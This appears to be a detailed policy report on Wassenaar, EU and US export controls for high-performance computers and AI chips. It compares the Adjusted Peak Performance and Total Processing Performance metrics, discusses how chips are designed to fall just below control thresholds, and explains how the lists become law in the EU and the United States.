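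*Revising Export Control Lists* recounts how new designs repeatedly defeated CoCom's definitions of a powerful computer, and how networking later let people build a supercomputer out of many uncontrolled machines. By its account, regulators eventually concluded that they could not really control the hardware and turned to software. That judgement now looks too sweeping. Training a large AI model requires thousands of processors that exchange data very quickly, so a loose network of ordinary machines is a poor substitute. Governments have also gone back to defining chips. The European Commission, for example, added some advanced computing chips to the EU list in September 2026, The Brussels Times reported.

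Members should not normally list an item that another regime controls, unless they need wider coverage or have different concerns. This is the easiest criterion for a general-purpose chip to meet, because the other three regimes' lists are meant to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons.

A data-centre chip thus has a reasonable case for listing, with real doubts about availability and enforcement. But the criteria have no scoring system, and nobody rules on whether an item meets them. Members could agree to list a chip despite those doubts, and a single member could block a chip that met every criterion. In practice, the criteria give delegates a common set of arguments, which is useful mainly when all of them are looking for agreement.

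### The Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists

Members can also place items from the dual-use list on the Sensitive List, and they choose the Very Sensitive List from those items. Griffiths counted 170 entries on the Sensitive List and 80 on the Very Sensitive List in early 2020. The military test becomes stricter at each level. Members report individual refusals and regular figures on approvals only for items on the Sensitive List, including those on the Very Sensitive List. The advice to decide every licence case by case applies only to the Very Sensitive List.

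| | Dual-use list only | Sensitive List | Very Sensitive List |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Military test** | Major or key element of military capabilities | Key element directly related to advanced conventional capabilities | Key element essential for the most advanced conventional capabilities |
| **Refused licences** | Totals twice a year | Individual report within 60 days | Individual report within 60 days |
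| **Approved exports** | No routine report | Totals twice a year | Totals twice a year |
| **Suggested licensing** | Broad licences possible | Broad licences possible | Case by case, with extra checks |

Reports on approved exports give the item, the number of units and the destination, but not the buyer. Other governments can use the reports to see whether a country is building up a large stock of sensitive equipment from several suppliers, which no single supplier could see from its own licences.

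For most listed items, a government may issue a broad licence that lets exporters ship unlimited quantities to approved countries or customers, provided they keep records. The guidance for the Very Sensitive List recommends a separate decision on each export. Officials from several agencies should consider whether the quantity and technical level fit the stated use, and whether the customer is genuine. They may visit the customer before deciding and again after delivery, and may require a promise not to re-export the item without permission. Members adopted this guidance in 2000 and updated it in 2022. It is not binding, and the 2000 version states that not every member follows all of it.

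A data-centre chip would be harder to get onto the Sensitive List than onto the main one. Under a note to the criteria, members should leave out "general commercially applied materials or components", and a processor that cloud companies buy by the hundred thousand fits that description fairly well. The sponsor could propose a higher threshold that covered only the most advanced chips, or rely on another note that allows exceptions in special circumstances. If neither worked, members would still have to license exports of the chip, but they would not regularly report to each other how many they had approved. Two governments could then apply the same entry very differently for years without other members finding out from the Arrangement's reports.

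### Removing and loosening entries

Most entries have no expiry date, so they stay on the list until members agree to change them, even if the technology has become commonplace. A government that wants to remove an entry uses the same form and yearly cycle. It usually argues that the item no longer meets one of the criteria, for instance by showing that countries outside the group now sell an equivalent.

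Members have often loosened controls on computers by raising the speed threshold rather than removing the entry. This lets them stop controlling ordinary machines while still controlling the fastest ones, but they have to predict how quickly ordinary machines will improve. In the 1990s, a proposed change took around two years to reach national controls, and computer performance was likely to double in that time.

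Suppose that ordinary servers run at a speed of 10 when a delegation drafts its proposal, that speeds double every two years, and that the new threshold takes two years to apply. A threshold of 15 would exempt ordinary servers at the time of drafting, but by the time it applied they would run at 20 and need licences. To exempt them for another two years, the members would have to set the threshold at about 40, four times the speed of ordinary servers at the time of drafting. If progress then slowed, that threshold would exempt much more powerful computers than the members intended.

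If members set a control threshold too low, licensing offices spend their time on routine sales and exporters lose business to competitors outside the group. If they set it too high, militarily useful machines leave without a licence, and members cannot get them back by lowering the threshold later. Members revised the entry for high-performance computers again in 2022, according to the secretariat's chapter in the WTO guide.

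### The 2025 and 2026 Plenaries

The most recent Plenary with published results met in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025, with Japan in the chair. Members updated or clarified entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, equipment for surveying the seabed, parachutes and paragliders, and ceramic composite materials. The lasers included types that car makers, shipbuilders and aerospace companies often use. Members also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems from the list.

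The Wassenaar Arrangement's statement on these results mentions no newly controlled items and no changes to the controls on advanced chips. A year earlier, the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) announced new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making metal powders used in 3D printing. The change closest to chips was a clarified entry on coated wafers for semiconductor manufacturing. The statements give only examples, so they cannot rule out smaller changes to the electronics entries. The Arrangement publishes the full lists and a summary of all changes separately. Still, a new control on AI chips would have been the most closely watched change in years, so the chair is very unlikely to have left it out.

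The next Plenary was due to meet in Vienna in December 2026 under South Korea's chairmanship. In 2024 and 2025, the chair issued a statement on the Plenary's last day. No statement on the 2026 results appeared to be public by 5 December.

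## How the lists measure computers and chips

A government that wants to control computers has to decide which calculations to count, because a computer's speed depends on the type of calculation. A machine that is excellent at simulating a nuclear explosion may be mediocre at training a language model, and vice versa. The Wassenaar list counts only high-precision arithmetic, while the US controls on AI chips count arithmetic at any precision. The two measures now rank some machines in opposite order.

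### What Categories 3 and 4 cover

Every category of the dual-use list has five parts: equipment and components, machines for testing and production, materials, software, and technology, meaning know-how such as designs. The EU's list, Annex I, has the same structure. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) replaced the whole annex in November 2025. The new annex's Wassenaar items follow the regime's list of 5 December 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), though the annex also has some entries that the regime never adopted.

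Category 3, electronics, covers microwave amplifiers, fast analogue-to-digital converters, high-energy capacitors and solar cells for spacecraft. It also covers much of what a chip factory needs, including lithography machines that print features of 45 nanometres or smaller. Some chips are listed because they withstand radiation or extreme temperatures, but the category has no general speed threshold for processors. One entry does, however, control the technology for developing processor cores that produce more than four 64-bit results per clock cycle, which is modest by current standards. A company may therefore need a licence to send a core's design abroad but not to ship the finished chip.

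Category 4 (computers) lists machines that work below -45°C or above 85°C, radiation-hardened machines, digital computers above a certain speed, and boards for combining processors into a computer above that speed. It also covers equipment that links separate computers at more than 2 gigabytes per second, with exceptions for ordinary network hardware, and systems for delivering intrusion software, a kind of hacking tool.

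The Wassenaar list's entry for "neural computers" describes hardware that can itself change the strength and number of the connections between its components, as a brain does. An ordinary AI chip stores those strengths as numbers in memory and does arithmetic on them, so the entry fits it poorly despite its name. Whether an AI server is on the list as a computer depends mainly on the speed limit.

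### Adjusted Peak Performance

The list measures a computer's speed by its Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). An exporter first finds how many 64-bit additions and multiplications each processor can do per clock cycle, and multiplies that by the number of cycles per second. This gives the processor's peak rate, R. The exporter then multiplies each rate by a weight, W, and adds up the results:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

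The lists measure a computer's performance in Weighted TeraFLOPS (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. A vector processor applies one instruction to a long row of numbers at once, and to qualify it needs at least eight registers that each hold 64 numbers. Computers above 70 WT are listed. The limit is a stricter 24 WT for software and technology used to develop or produce computers.

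These figures are from the EU list of November 2025. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page gives the December 2025 version as the latest, and the changes the chair announced that month did not include computers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that runs dual-use controls, calculated APP for several processors in *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). An AMD Opteron, a common server processor, ran at 2.6 gigahertz and did two operations per cycle. Its peak rate was therefore 0.0052 teraflops (trillions of operations per second), which was multiplied by a weight of 0.3 to give an APP of 0.00156 WT. A processor in the Cray X1E, a vector supercomputer, was about three and a half times as fast but scored about ten times as high because vector processors had a higher weight. BIS justified the difference in weights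 by the share of peak speed each type reached in practice on the programs that mattered.

The score also depends heavily on which processors count as one computer. In BIS's examples, a Cray XT3 with 4,096 Opterons scored 6.4 WT because Cray had linked them with its own special network. A cluster of four-processor servers joined by ordinary Ethernet scored 0.006 WT, regardless of how many servers it had, because only the processors within one server counted. The likely reason is that anyone could buy ordinary servers and cables separately and connect them after delivery.

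The current rule is similar. Exporters add up the performance of processors that are built to work together and share memory, meaning that any of them can reach any part of the system's memory directly through hardware. They do not add up processors that communicate over local networks or through software. The 2006 US text also required adding up processors in machines like the XT3, which used specially designed hardware without sharing memory. The 2025 EU list does not include this requirement.

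### From MTOPS to 70 Weighted TeraFLOPS

APP replaced Composite Theoretical Performance, which the United States used from August 1991 to April 2006. The older measure was expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Industry and Security said it failed because it no longer ranked computers correctly, overstating the power of machines built from ordinary processors compared with true vector supercomputers, and because it had become very hard to calculate. Exporters sometimes needed a manufacturer's confidential design details, and even with those details, experts disagreed about the result.

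The United States and Japan proposed APP in 2005, and the Wassenaar members accepted it unanimously. US regulations switched to APP on 24 April 2006. The old limits were not converted at a fixed rate. A US limit of 190,000 MTOPS became 0.75 WT, while the limit for North Korea, 2,000 MTOPS, became 0.0004 WT. The higher limit went from 95 times the lower one to almost 1,900 times.

The members have since raised the limit for computers seven times:

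| Agreed | APP limit |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.75 WT |
| December 2009 | 1.5 WT |
| December 2011 | 3 WT |
| December 2014 | 8 WT |
| December 2015 | 12.5 WT |
| December 2016 | 16 WT |
| December 2017 | 29 WT |
| By the end of 2022 | 70 WT |

The limit is now 93 times as high as in 2005. National law sometimes lagged well behind these decisions. According to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, the United States had still not applied the 2009 increase by February 2011, when the president sent Congress a report on high-performance computers.

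Faster commercial hardware was the main reason for the increases. The Wassenaar Arrangement gives "technological change and market trends" among its general reasons for updating the lists, but it does not publish the arguments for each change. The later increases fit Nvidia's product history. The company sells servers with eight graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. If all eight count together, its 2016 server with P100 chips scores 12.7 WT, just over the limit of 12.5 then in force, and that December the members raised the limit to 16. The V100 server of 2017 scores about 19, and they raised the limit to 29. The A100 server of 2020 scores about 47, and the next limit was 70. This could be a coincidence, but each new limit was high enough to exclude a commercial server that exceeded the previous one.

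Nvidia's next server, with H100 chips, scores about 161 WT. The members had not raised the limit again by December 2024, although H100 servers had been on sale for about two years.

### Why AI needs a different measure

A computer stores each number in a fixed quantity of bits. With 64 bits it can keep about 16 significant digits, with 16 bits about three, and with 4 bits it can distinguish only 16 values. Physical simulations usually need 64 bits because they feed the result of each step into the next, often millions of times, and small rounding errors can grow until the answer is useless.

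Neural networks can work with much less precise arithmetic. They add up so many products that many of the rounding errors cancel out, and training can adjust the network to cope with much of the rest. Short numbers also take up less memory and need much smaller circuits, so far more of them fit on a chip. AI developers have therefore moved much of their work from 32-bit numbers to 16, then 8 and in some cases 4. APP counts none of this work. A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, however fast it is.

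The US measure, Total Processing Performance (TPP), counts it. It starts from the multiply-accumulate operation, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. This is the basic step of a neural network. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length)

The formula includes the 2 because data sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. In practice, an exporter multiplies the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Exporters must leave out any speed gain from skipping zeros in the data, which often doubles the advertised figure.

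Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. This puts different number formats on one scale. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and its TPP is about 15,800 either way.

The US rules also use performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its processing silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors. Using density prevents manufacturers from easily getting around a TPP limit by splitting a design into smaller chips. For example, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 6. If the manufacturer splits the design into three equal chips, each has a TPP of only 1,600, but the density is still 6.

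Entry 3A090 of the US Commerce Control List combines the two measures:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The three smaller chips would therefore still be on the list, but four chips with a TPP of 1,200 each would not. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, which keeps most gaming hardware off the list. A companion entry, 4A090, covers computers that contain listed chips.

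These limits date from October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the entry a year after creating it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, made many other changes to the US chip rules, but its summary of changes includes no new limits for individual chips.

### An H100 server and a B300 server

Nvidia's published figures show how differently the two measures rate the same hardware. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022 for both scientific computing and AI. It removed most of the 64-bit circuits from the B300, an AI chip from 2025.

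An H100 has a peak of 67 teraflops on 64-bit numbers, which is consistent with an entry in the supercomputer ranking TOP500 (2025). The ranking lists Nano 5, a Taiwanese machine built from H100 servers, with a peak of 19.01 petaflops (19,010 teraflops). The number of cores implies 35 servers, so each has a peak of about 543 teraflops. The eight H100s in each server account for 536 of these, and its two ordinary processors for the other 7.

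Nvidia's GPUs handle numbers in groups of 32, too few to meet the definition of a vector processor, so their weight is 0.3. Eight H100s, each with a 64-bit peak of 67 teraflops, have an APP of 8 × 67 × 0.3, or about 161 WT. Eight B300s have a combined 64-bit peak of only about 10 teraflops, so their APP is about 3 WT.

The order is reversed on TPP. A B300 in an eight-chip server peaks at about 13,500 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, and multiplying that by 4 gives a TPP of 54,000. The 4-bit figure counts because the result for 8-bit numbers is lower, at 36,000.

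| | Eight H100s | Eight B300s |
|---|---|---|
| **64-bit peak, whole server** | 536 teraflops | 10 teraflops |
| **APP, whole server** | 161 WT | 3 WT |
| **Above the Wassenaar limit of 70 WT?** | Yes | No |
| **8-bit peak, per chip** | 1,979 teraflops | 4,500 teraflops |
| **TPP, per chip** | 15,800 | 54,000 |
| **Above the US limit of 4,800?** | Yes | Yes |

The B300 server's APP is less than a fiftieth of the H100 server's, yet the B300 server is more than twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. Its speed on 4-bit numbers is almost seven times the H100 server's speed on 8-bit numbers. These are theoretical peaks, and real speeds depend on memory and software, but the B300 server is clearly the better machine for AI.

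The Wassenaar speed limit thus covers the older server but not the newer one. Under the US entries, both need a licence for covered destinations. The EU list of November 2025 would also cover both, but only through an entry with a TPP limit of 6,000 that EU states added outside the regime. A B300 server could still need a licence under another Wassenaar entry, such as one for its encryption functions, but such entries are unrelated to its value for AI.

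The H100 server exceeds the limit only if its eight chips count as one computer. They appear to meet the test for shared memory, because Nvidia's links let each GPU read the others' memory directly. If a licensing office decided otherwise, it would rate each GPU separately at 20 WT, which is below the limit. A single H100 still has a higher APP than the largest Cray X1E in BIS's guide, which had 1,024 processors and an APP of 16.6 WT.

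The members could not solve this problem by lowering the APP limit. They would have to set it below 3 WT to cover eight B300s. The two ordinary processors in an H100 server alone score about 2 WT, and newer models are faster, so exporters would soon need licences for common office servers. Only a measure that counts operations on short numbers can separate the B300 from those machines.

### Ways around a threshold

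TPP has weaknesses too, and some of them would affect any fixed number.

Designers can make chips that fall just below a control's limit. When the United States first restricted AI chips in October 2022, the list entry covered only chips that combined high processing speed with very fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chip in China as the H800. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, cite BIS's assessment that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". They add that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s.

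BIS dropped the test for interconnect speed in 2023 and added one for performance density. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.9, just below the nearest limits of 2,400 and 3.2. The H20 also had more memory than the H100, and its memory was faster. Neither TPP nor performance density measures memory, which matters greatly for running a trained model.

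Buyers can also combine weaker chips. By their specifications, seven H20s match one H100. The buyer pays for more chips, electricity and networking, and loses some speed because the chips have to exchange more data, but a determined state can accept both. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the US controls assume someone can stop buyers from combining weaker chips but don't provide a way to do it.

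APP is an even weaker measure of the Nano 5 supercomputer. Its 35 servers would together score about 5,700 WT, but they communicate over InfiniBand, which BIS's guide lists among the ordinary networks that do not count. The APP of the whole supercomputer is therefore that of one server.

The US rule of November 2026 does add up the performance of chips. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will give companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s or 220 B300s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one. The licence requirement applies only to chips already on the US list, so it would not cover a data centre full of slower, unlisted chips.

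TPP limits become outdated as chips improve, as the APP limit did. They have not changed since 2023, when the H100 had about three times the TPP of the main limit. The B300 has eleven times. Cheaper products are also reaching the limit. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,300 and was already over the limit in 2023. BIS could raise the limit, but companies could then freely export chips that were worth controlling in 2023, and enough of those chips together can still train a capable model.

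The measure itself can also become outdated. MTOPS was used for about 15 years, and APP has been used for 20. Raising the APP threshold kept ordinary servers outside the controls, but APP still does not count the kind of arithmetic that AI chips mostly do.

### The case for a clear number

Regulators know about these problems but still use thresholds. In its 2006 guide, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that a computer's rating must be easy to calculate, independent of software, open to government audit, and a single number. It accepted that such a number could not reflect real performance exactly. Better tuning of a program can double its speed on the same machine, so a rating based on test runs could change after export.

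A peak rate from a data sheet avoids this. A customs officer in Rotterdam and a licensing official in Tokyo can reach the same answer without seeing the computer run, and the exporter can work out that answer before signing a contract. Customs services outside the Arrangement can also use the number. Hong Kong's control list, for example, has the same 24 WT limit for software.

Broader wording can make a control hard to apply. The 2022 US rule covered the new AI chip entries and any other listed item that matched their performance. Companies complained that this could be impossible to apply, because they would have to test products across the whole list against the new limits. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that the rule needed a more conventional structure and named nine specific entries instead. It also simplified the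 calculation for chips, but rejected one commenter's claim that only a small group of experts could understand the rules.

Officials can misapply even a simple formula that anyone can check with a calculator. A note in the EU's 2025 entry for AI chips wrongly states that a chip reaches the limit of 6,000 with 300 teraflops at 16 bits. The correct figure is 375 teraflops, since 300 × 16 is only 4,800, which happens to be the US limit.

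The case for a clear number is therefore strong, but it supports total processing performance (TPP) as much as adjusted peak performance (APP). The Wassenaar members replaced a failing measure in 2005, though Russia has since begun blocking new entries.

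## How the list becomes law in the European Union and the United States

The European Union and the United States have both written the Wassenaar limit for computers, 70 Weighted TeraFLOPS (WT), into law almost word for word, under the same code, 4A003. They differ in what they can control without a regime's agreement. The EU ties its common list to commitments that governments have accepted, while US law requires officials to seek agreement in the regimes but lets them act without it.

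### From Vienna to Annex I

The EU has had common rules on dual-use exports since 1994. At first, a trade regulation set the licensing rules and a separate foreign-policy decision contained the list. Since 2000, the list has been an annex to the regulation. Annex I of the current law, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), combines the lists of the four regimes with controls from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

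Article 3 requires a licence, which the Regulation calls an authorisation, for every export of an item in Annex I. "Export" includes emailing listed software to someone outside the EU or describing listed technology to them over the telephone.

Article 17 empowers the European Commission, the EU's executive, to amend the list in Annex I "in conformity with the relevant obligations and commitments" that member states have accepted in the regimes or under treaties. The Commission therefore has to update the list when the regimes change theirs, even if they loosen a control. Article 17 does not allow it to add a chip merely because its own experts consider the chip dangerous.

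Suppose the Wassenaar members agree in December to raise the computer limit from 70 to 200 WT. The Commission drafts a new Annex I, consults experts from all 27 member states and adopts a delegated act, a measure that changes part of a law without the full legislative process. It then sends the act to the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit. Each has two months to object, and either can extend that period by two more. Either can block the act by objecting, but they can't amend it.

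The Council needs a qualified majority to object, so a single EU government that could have vetoed the new limit in Vienna cannot veto it in Brussels. If neither the Council nor the European Parliament objects, the Commission publishes the act in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 32, the Regulation applies directly in every member state, so no national parliament has to vote on the new limit.

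Updates used to be slower because, until 2014, the Parliament and the Council had to pass full legislation to change Annex I. They left it unchanged from 2009 to 2012.

The European Commission's power to amend the list runs for five years at a time and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. The first period ran to September 2026, so the Parliament and the Council had until June to object. The Commission was supposed to report to them by December 2025 on how it had used the power, but the cover note to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) is dated 24 July 2026, after the deadline for objections. The Commission announced its next update on 14 September, so the power had evidently renewed.

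### A promise that Cyprus never made

Every EU country except Cyprus takes part in the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the EU itself is not a Participating State. The relevant commitments on computers and chips therefore come from those 26 countries. The EU does belong to the Australia Group, which helps explain why Article 17 also mentions commitments of the Union "where applicable".

Annex I legally binds Cyprus, even though Cyprus is not in the Wassenaar Arrangement and never made the political commitment behind the list. A company in Limassol needs a licence to export a listed computer, just as a company in Hamburg does, and Cyprus must have penalties for companies that export without one. Cyprus can send an expert to the Commission's consultations and vote in the Council, but it has no seat in the meetings where 42 other states settle the text. A country outside the EU that copies the Wassenaar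 list can stop at any time, but Cyprus would break EU law if it stopped applying Annex I.

Article 17 refers to commitments that "Member States" have accepted as regime members, without specifying how many states. It can hardly require all 27 to be members, because Cyprus is outside Wassenaar and every Wassenaar update would then be unlawful. The meaning became important once Russia started blocking new entries to the list. The European Commission (2025) based part of that year's update on further commitments that all the member states had reported accepting, although the regime had not adopted them.

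### Licences and national lists

EU law determines which items need a licence, and national authorities decide whether to grant one. An exporter applies in the country where it is established, and a licence from that country is valid throughout the EU. Under Article 15, officials must consider the commitments their country has accepted in the regimes. EU licensing offices therefore have a legal duty to consider the purposes in Wassenaar's founding document, even though members promise only to "seek" them.

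The EU also has a much stricter rule than Wassenaar for sales that another member has refused. Wassenaar members at most report afterwards that they have approved such a sale. Under Article 16 of the EU's regulation, an authority must first check whether another EU country has refused an essentially identical transaction and, if so, consult that country. The country has ten working days to answer, or 30 at most. The authority can still approve the sale, but it has to explain its decision to all the other member states.

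One EU country can veto another's export licence in one situation. If a company applies for an individual licence in France but the goods are in Belgium, France must consult Belgium, and a Belgian objection binds France. Most exports to a short list of close partners are exempt from this rule. Since CoCom closed in 1994, few governments have accepted a similar veto over their own exports.

Article 9 also lets member states control items that are not in Annex I, for reasons of public security or human rights. Many of the recent national controls take the form of a list, and Article 10 gives such a list a limited effect in the rest of the EU.

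If Spain lists a processor that Annex I leaves out, it must notify the Commission and the other member states, and the Commission publishes the entry in all the EU's official languages. Spanish companies then need a licence for every export that the entry covers. A German company exporting the same processor needs one only if the German authorities tell it that the shipment may be meant for a use that threatens public security or human rights. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reported that the Commission published a new compilation of national control lists in July 2026, and that national controls cover all destinations outside the EU unless an entry specifies otherwise.

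The EU's internal market weakens a purely national control. A Spanish company could send its processors to Hamburg and export them from the EU there. Article 11 allows Spain to require a licence for the transfer to Hamburg, but only if the company or the authorities know that the goods will leave the EU, and only if nobody in Germany will process them first. Spain therefore cannot require this licence if a German firm will build the processors into servers. The finished servers might still need a licence in Germany, depending on Annex I or the German authorities.

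Catch-all controls also vary among the member states. Article 4 requires a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities inform the exporter that it may be for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Governments may also require a licence when the exporter has grounds to suspect such a use. The European Commission's *Information Note* (2026) lists these and other national choices, which exporters need because the regulation leaves so much to the member states.

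### The Export Control Reform Act

In the United States, Congress gave dual-use controls a permanent basis in August 2018, when it passed the Export Control Reform Act as part of the annual defence law. The Act's predecessor had lapsed in 2001, and for most of the next 17 years presidents kept the export rules in force by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year.

The Act leaves the list to the executive branch. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Commerce Control List as part of its regulations and amends it by publishing a rule in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Congress does not vote on changes agreed in Vienna and has no fixed period to object, although it could pass a law to overturn a rule. The Act also exempts BIS from the general requirement to invite public comment before issuing a rule.

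After the Wassenaar members revise their list, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) edits its own to match. Its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) adopted the decisions of December 2014, including a higher limit for computers. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) adopted the next year's increase. As the first title suggests, BIS sometimes uses the same rule to change US policies unrelated to the regime's decisions. An exporter who reads only the Wassenaar summary of changes can miss these policy changes.

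Each entry on the Commerce Control List gives one or more reasons for control. "Missile technology" generally marks items from the MTCR list, and "nuclear nonproliferation" marks items from the NSG list. "National security" is the usual reason for items from the Wassenaar list. The exporter finds the reason in the entry, then checks a table of countries to see whether an item controlled for that reason needs a licence for its destination.

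In US controls, the label "national security" generally marks items that are on the Wassenaar list. The AI chips that BIS controlled in October 2022 under a new entry, 3A090, were not on that list. Officials defended the control on national security grounds, but the main reason given in the entry was "regional stability". BIS has since used "national security" for some items that the regime has not adopted, so an exporter who wants to know whether other countries control the same item has to compare the texts of the control lists.

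### Section 1758

Under the Act, BIS can control an item without waiting for a regime to agree. According to the Act's statement of policy, multilateral controls are the most effective kind, and unilateral controls generally work less well when foreign companies sell the same item widely. The statement therefore calls for using unilateral controls sparingly, but it does not ban them.

Section 1758, now in the U.S. Code as *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, applies this approach to new technologies. The president must set up a regular process to identify technologies that are essential to national security and not covered by the main existing lists. Several departments, including Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, take part and must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect American research,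 and whether it would keep the technology from spreading. The public must also have a chance to comment.

Once the government has identified a technology, the Department of Commerce must control it. The department can choose the level of control, but as a rule it must at least require a licence for countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo like the one on China. The State Department must then propose the technology to the relevant regime. If the regime does not list it within three years, the control does not lapse automatically, and US agencies can decide whether national security justifies keeping it.

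The deadline is three years, which is also how long Wassenaar members can carry over a proposal, so the United States would usually know by then whether its first version had failed. But if a member is blocking new entries for political reasons, US officials can learn little from those three years about whether other governments want to control the technology.

In 2018, the section essentially wrote into law a procedure that BIS had announced in 2012, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*. Under that procedure, BIS could control any unlisted item that gave the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, as long as the government worked to make the control multilateral within three years. Congress turned this option into a duty during a debate about foreign investment, when some lawmakers worried that companies were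 transferring important technologies abroad in ways that existing law did not cover.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has found section 1758 hard to apply. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to ease path to export controls on critical technologies* points out that the Act defines neither "emerging" nor "foundational" and does not explain how to tell them apart. BIS asked the public for help with the definitions and drew criticism for its slow progress. It then proposed to stop sorting technologies into the two groups, which made sense because the law treats both the same way. BIS's *Emerging Technology Division* now assesses candidates by their maturity, the US lead, the supply chain and their availability abroad.

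The process can work as Congress intended. In August 2022 BIS adopted controls on four section 1758 technologies that the Wassenaar members had agreed to list the previous December, so other members were due to control them too. One was software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, an advanced type in which the gate, the part that switches the current, surrounds the channel on every side. But BIS can also use its general powers under the Act without starting the section 1758 process, so the United States can control a technology even if a proposal fails or is never made.

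### One computer entry in three texts

Fast digital computers are entry 4.A.3 on the Wassenaar list. The 4 stands for computers, the A for equipment and the 3 for the entry's place in the sequence. In EU and US law, the number becomes 4A003. The extra zeros leave room for entries from other regimes, such as 4A101, which in both systems is a computer entry from the MTCR list. The EU uses numbers from 501 for items it added without a regime's agreement.

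All three texts set the limit at 70 WT. The differences appear when someone tries to sell a machine.

Suppose a company makes a weather-forecasting computer that rates 100 WT and contains only processors below the US limits for AI chips. The company needs no licence to ship it from Rotterdam to Munich, because the computer stays inside the EU. If the buyer is in Tokyo, the company can use a general authorisation, a standing permission open to any exporter that meets its conditions. This authorisation covers a small group of partners that includes Japan and the United States. If the buyer is in Jakarta, the company must apply to the Dutch authorities for an individual licence and normally submit a statement of how the customer will use the computer. The licence usually lasts up to two years, and the company must keep its records for at least five years.

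The same computer, if exported from Boston, falls under the strictest "national security" column in the US country table. That column requires a licence for nearly every destination, though not for Canada or, since 2024, for Australia and Britain. A licence exception named after Adjusted Peak Performance lets companies export many computers to a long list of countries without applying for a licence, so exporters have to check both the table and the exception.

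US law also applies to the computer after delivery. If the buyer in Jakarta resells it to a company in another country, that sale may need US permission even though no American takes part. EU law has no general equivalent. Its definition of "re-export" covers foreign goods that leave the EU again, not goods that a customer abroad sells on. A Dutch official worried about resale has to address the risk before granting the licence, for example by asking the buyer for a written undertaking.

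| | Wassenaar 4.A.3 | EU 4A003 | US 4A003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit** | 70 WT | 70 WT | 70 WT |
| **Destinations** | Each member decides | All outside the EU | Nearly all |
| **Main exception** | Each member decides | General authorisation for close partners | Licence exception for many countries |
| **Resale abroad** | No common rule | Not generally covered | Often covered |
| **Penalties** | None | Each EU country sets its own | Fines, prison and loss of export rights |

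Article 25 of the EU regulation requires each country's penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" but sets no amounts, so two companies that illegally ship the same computer from Lisbon and Helsinki can face different penalties. The US Act provides for criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation and up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose civil fines and ban a company from US exports, which may hurt a chip distributor more than a fine.

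The US entry contains controls that have no basis in the Wassenaar text. It requires licences for some computers used with fingerprint equipment, for "crime control" reasons. A separate US entry, 4A994, starts at 0.0128 WT, more than 5,000 times below the Wassenaar limit. An ordinary laptop exceeds that threshold, but the entry matters mainly for heavily restricted destinations such as North Korea.

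If the Wassenaar members loosen the control on computers by raising the limit, the Commission has to raise the limit in Annex I as well. But BIS can remove a machine from 4A003 and still control its export to some countries under 4A994.

### From the Plenary to the law

The EU now takes a little under a year to apply a Wassenaar decision. Its 2025 update followed the Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024. According to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, the Commission adopted the update on 8 September 2025 and it entered into force on 15 November, 345 days after the date of that list.

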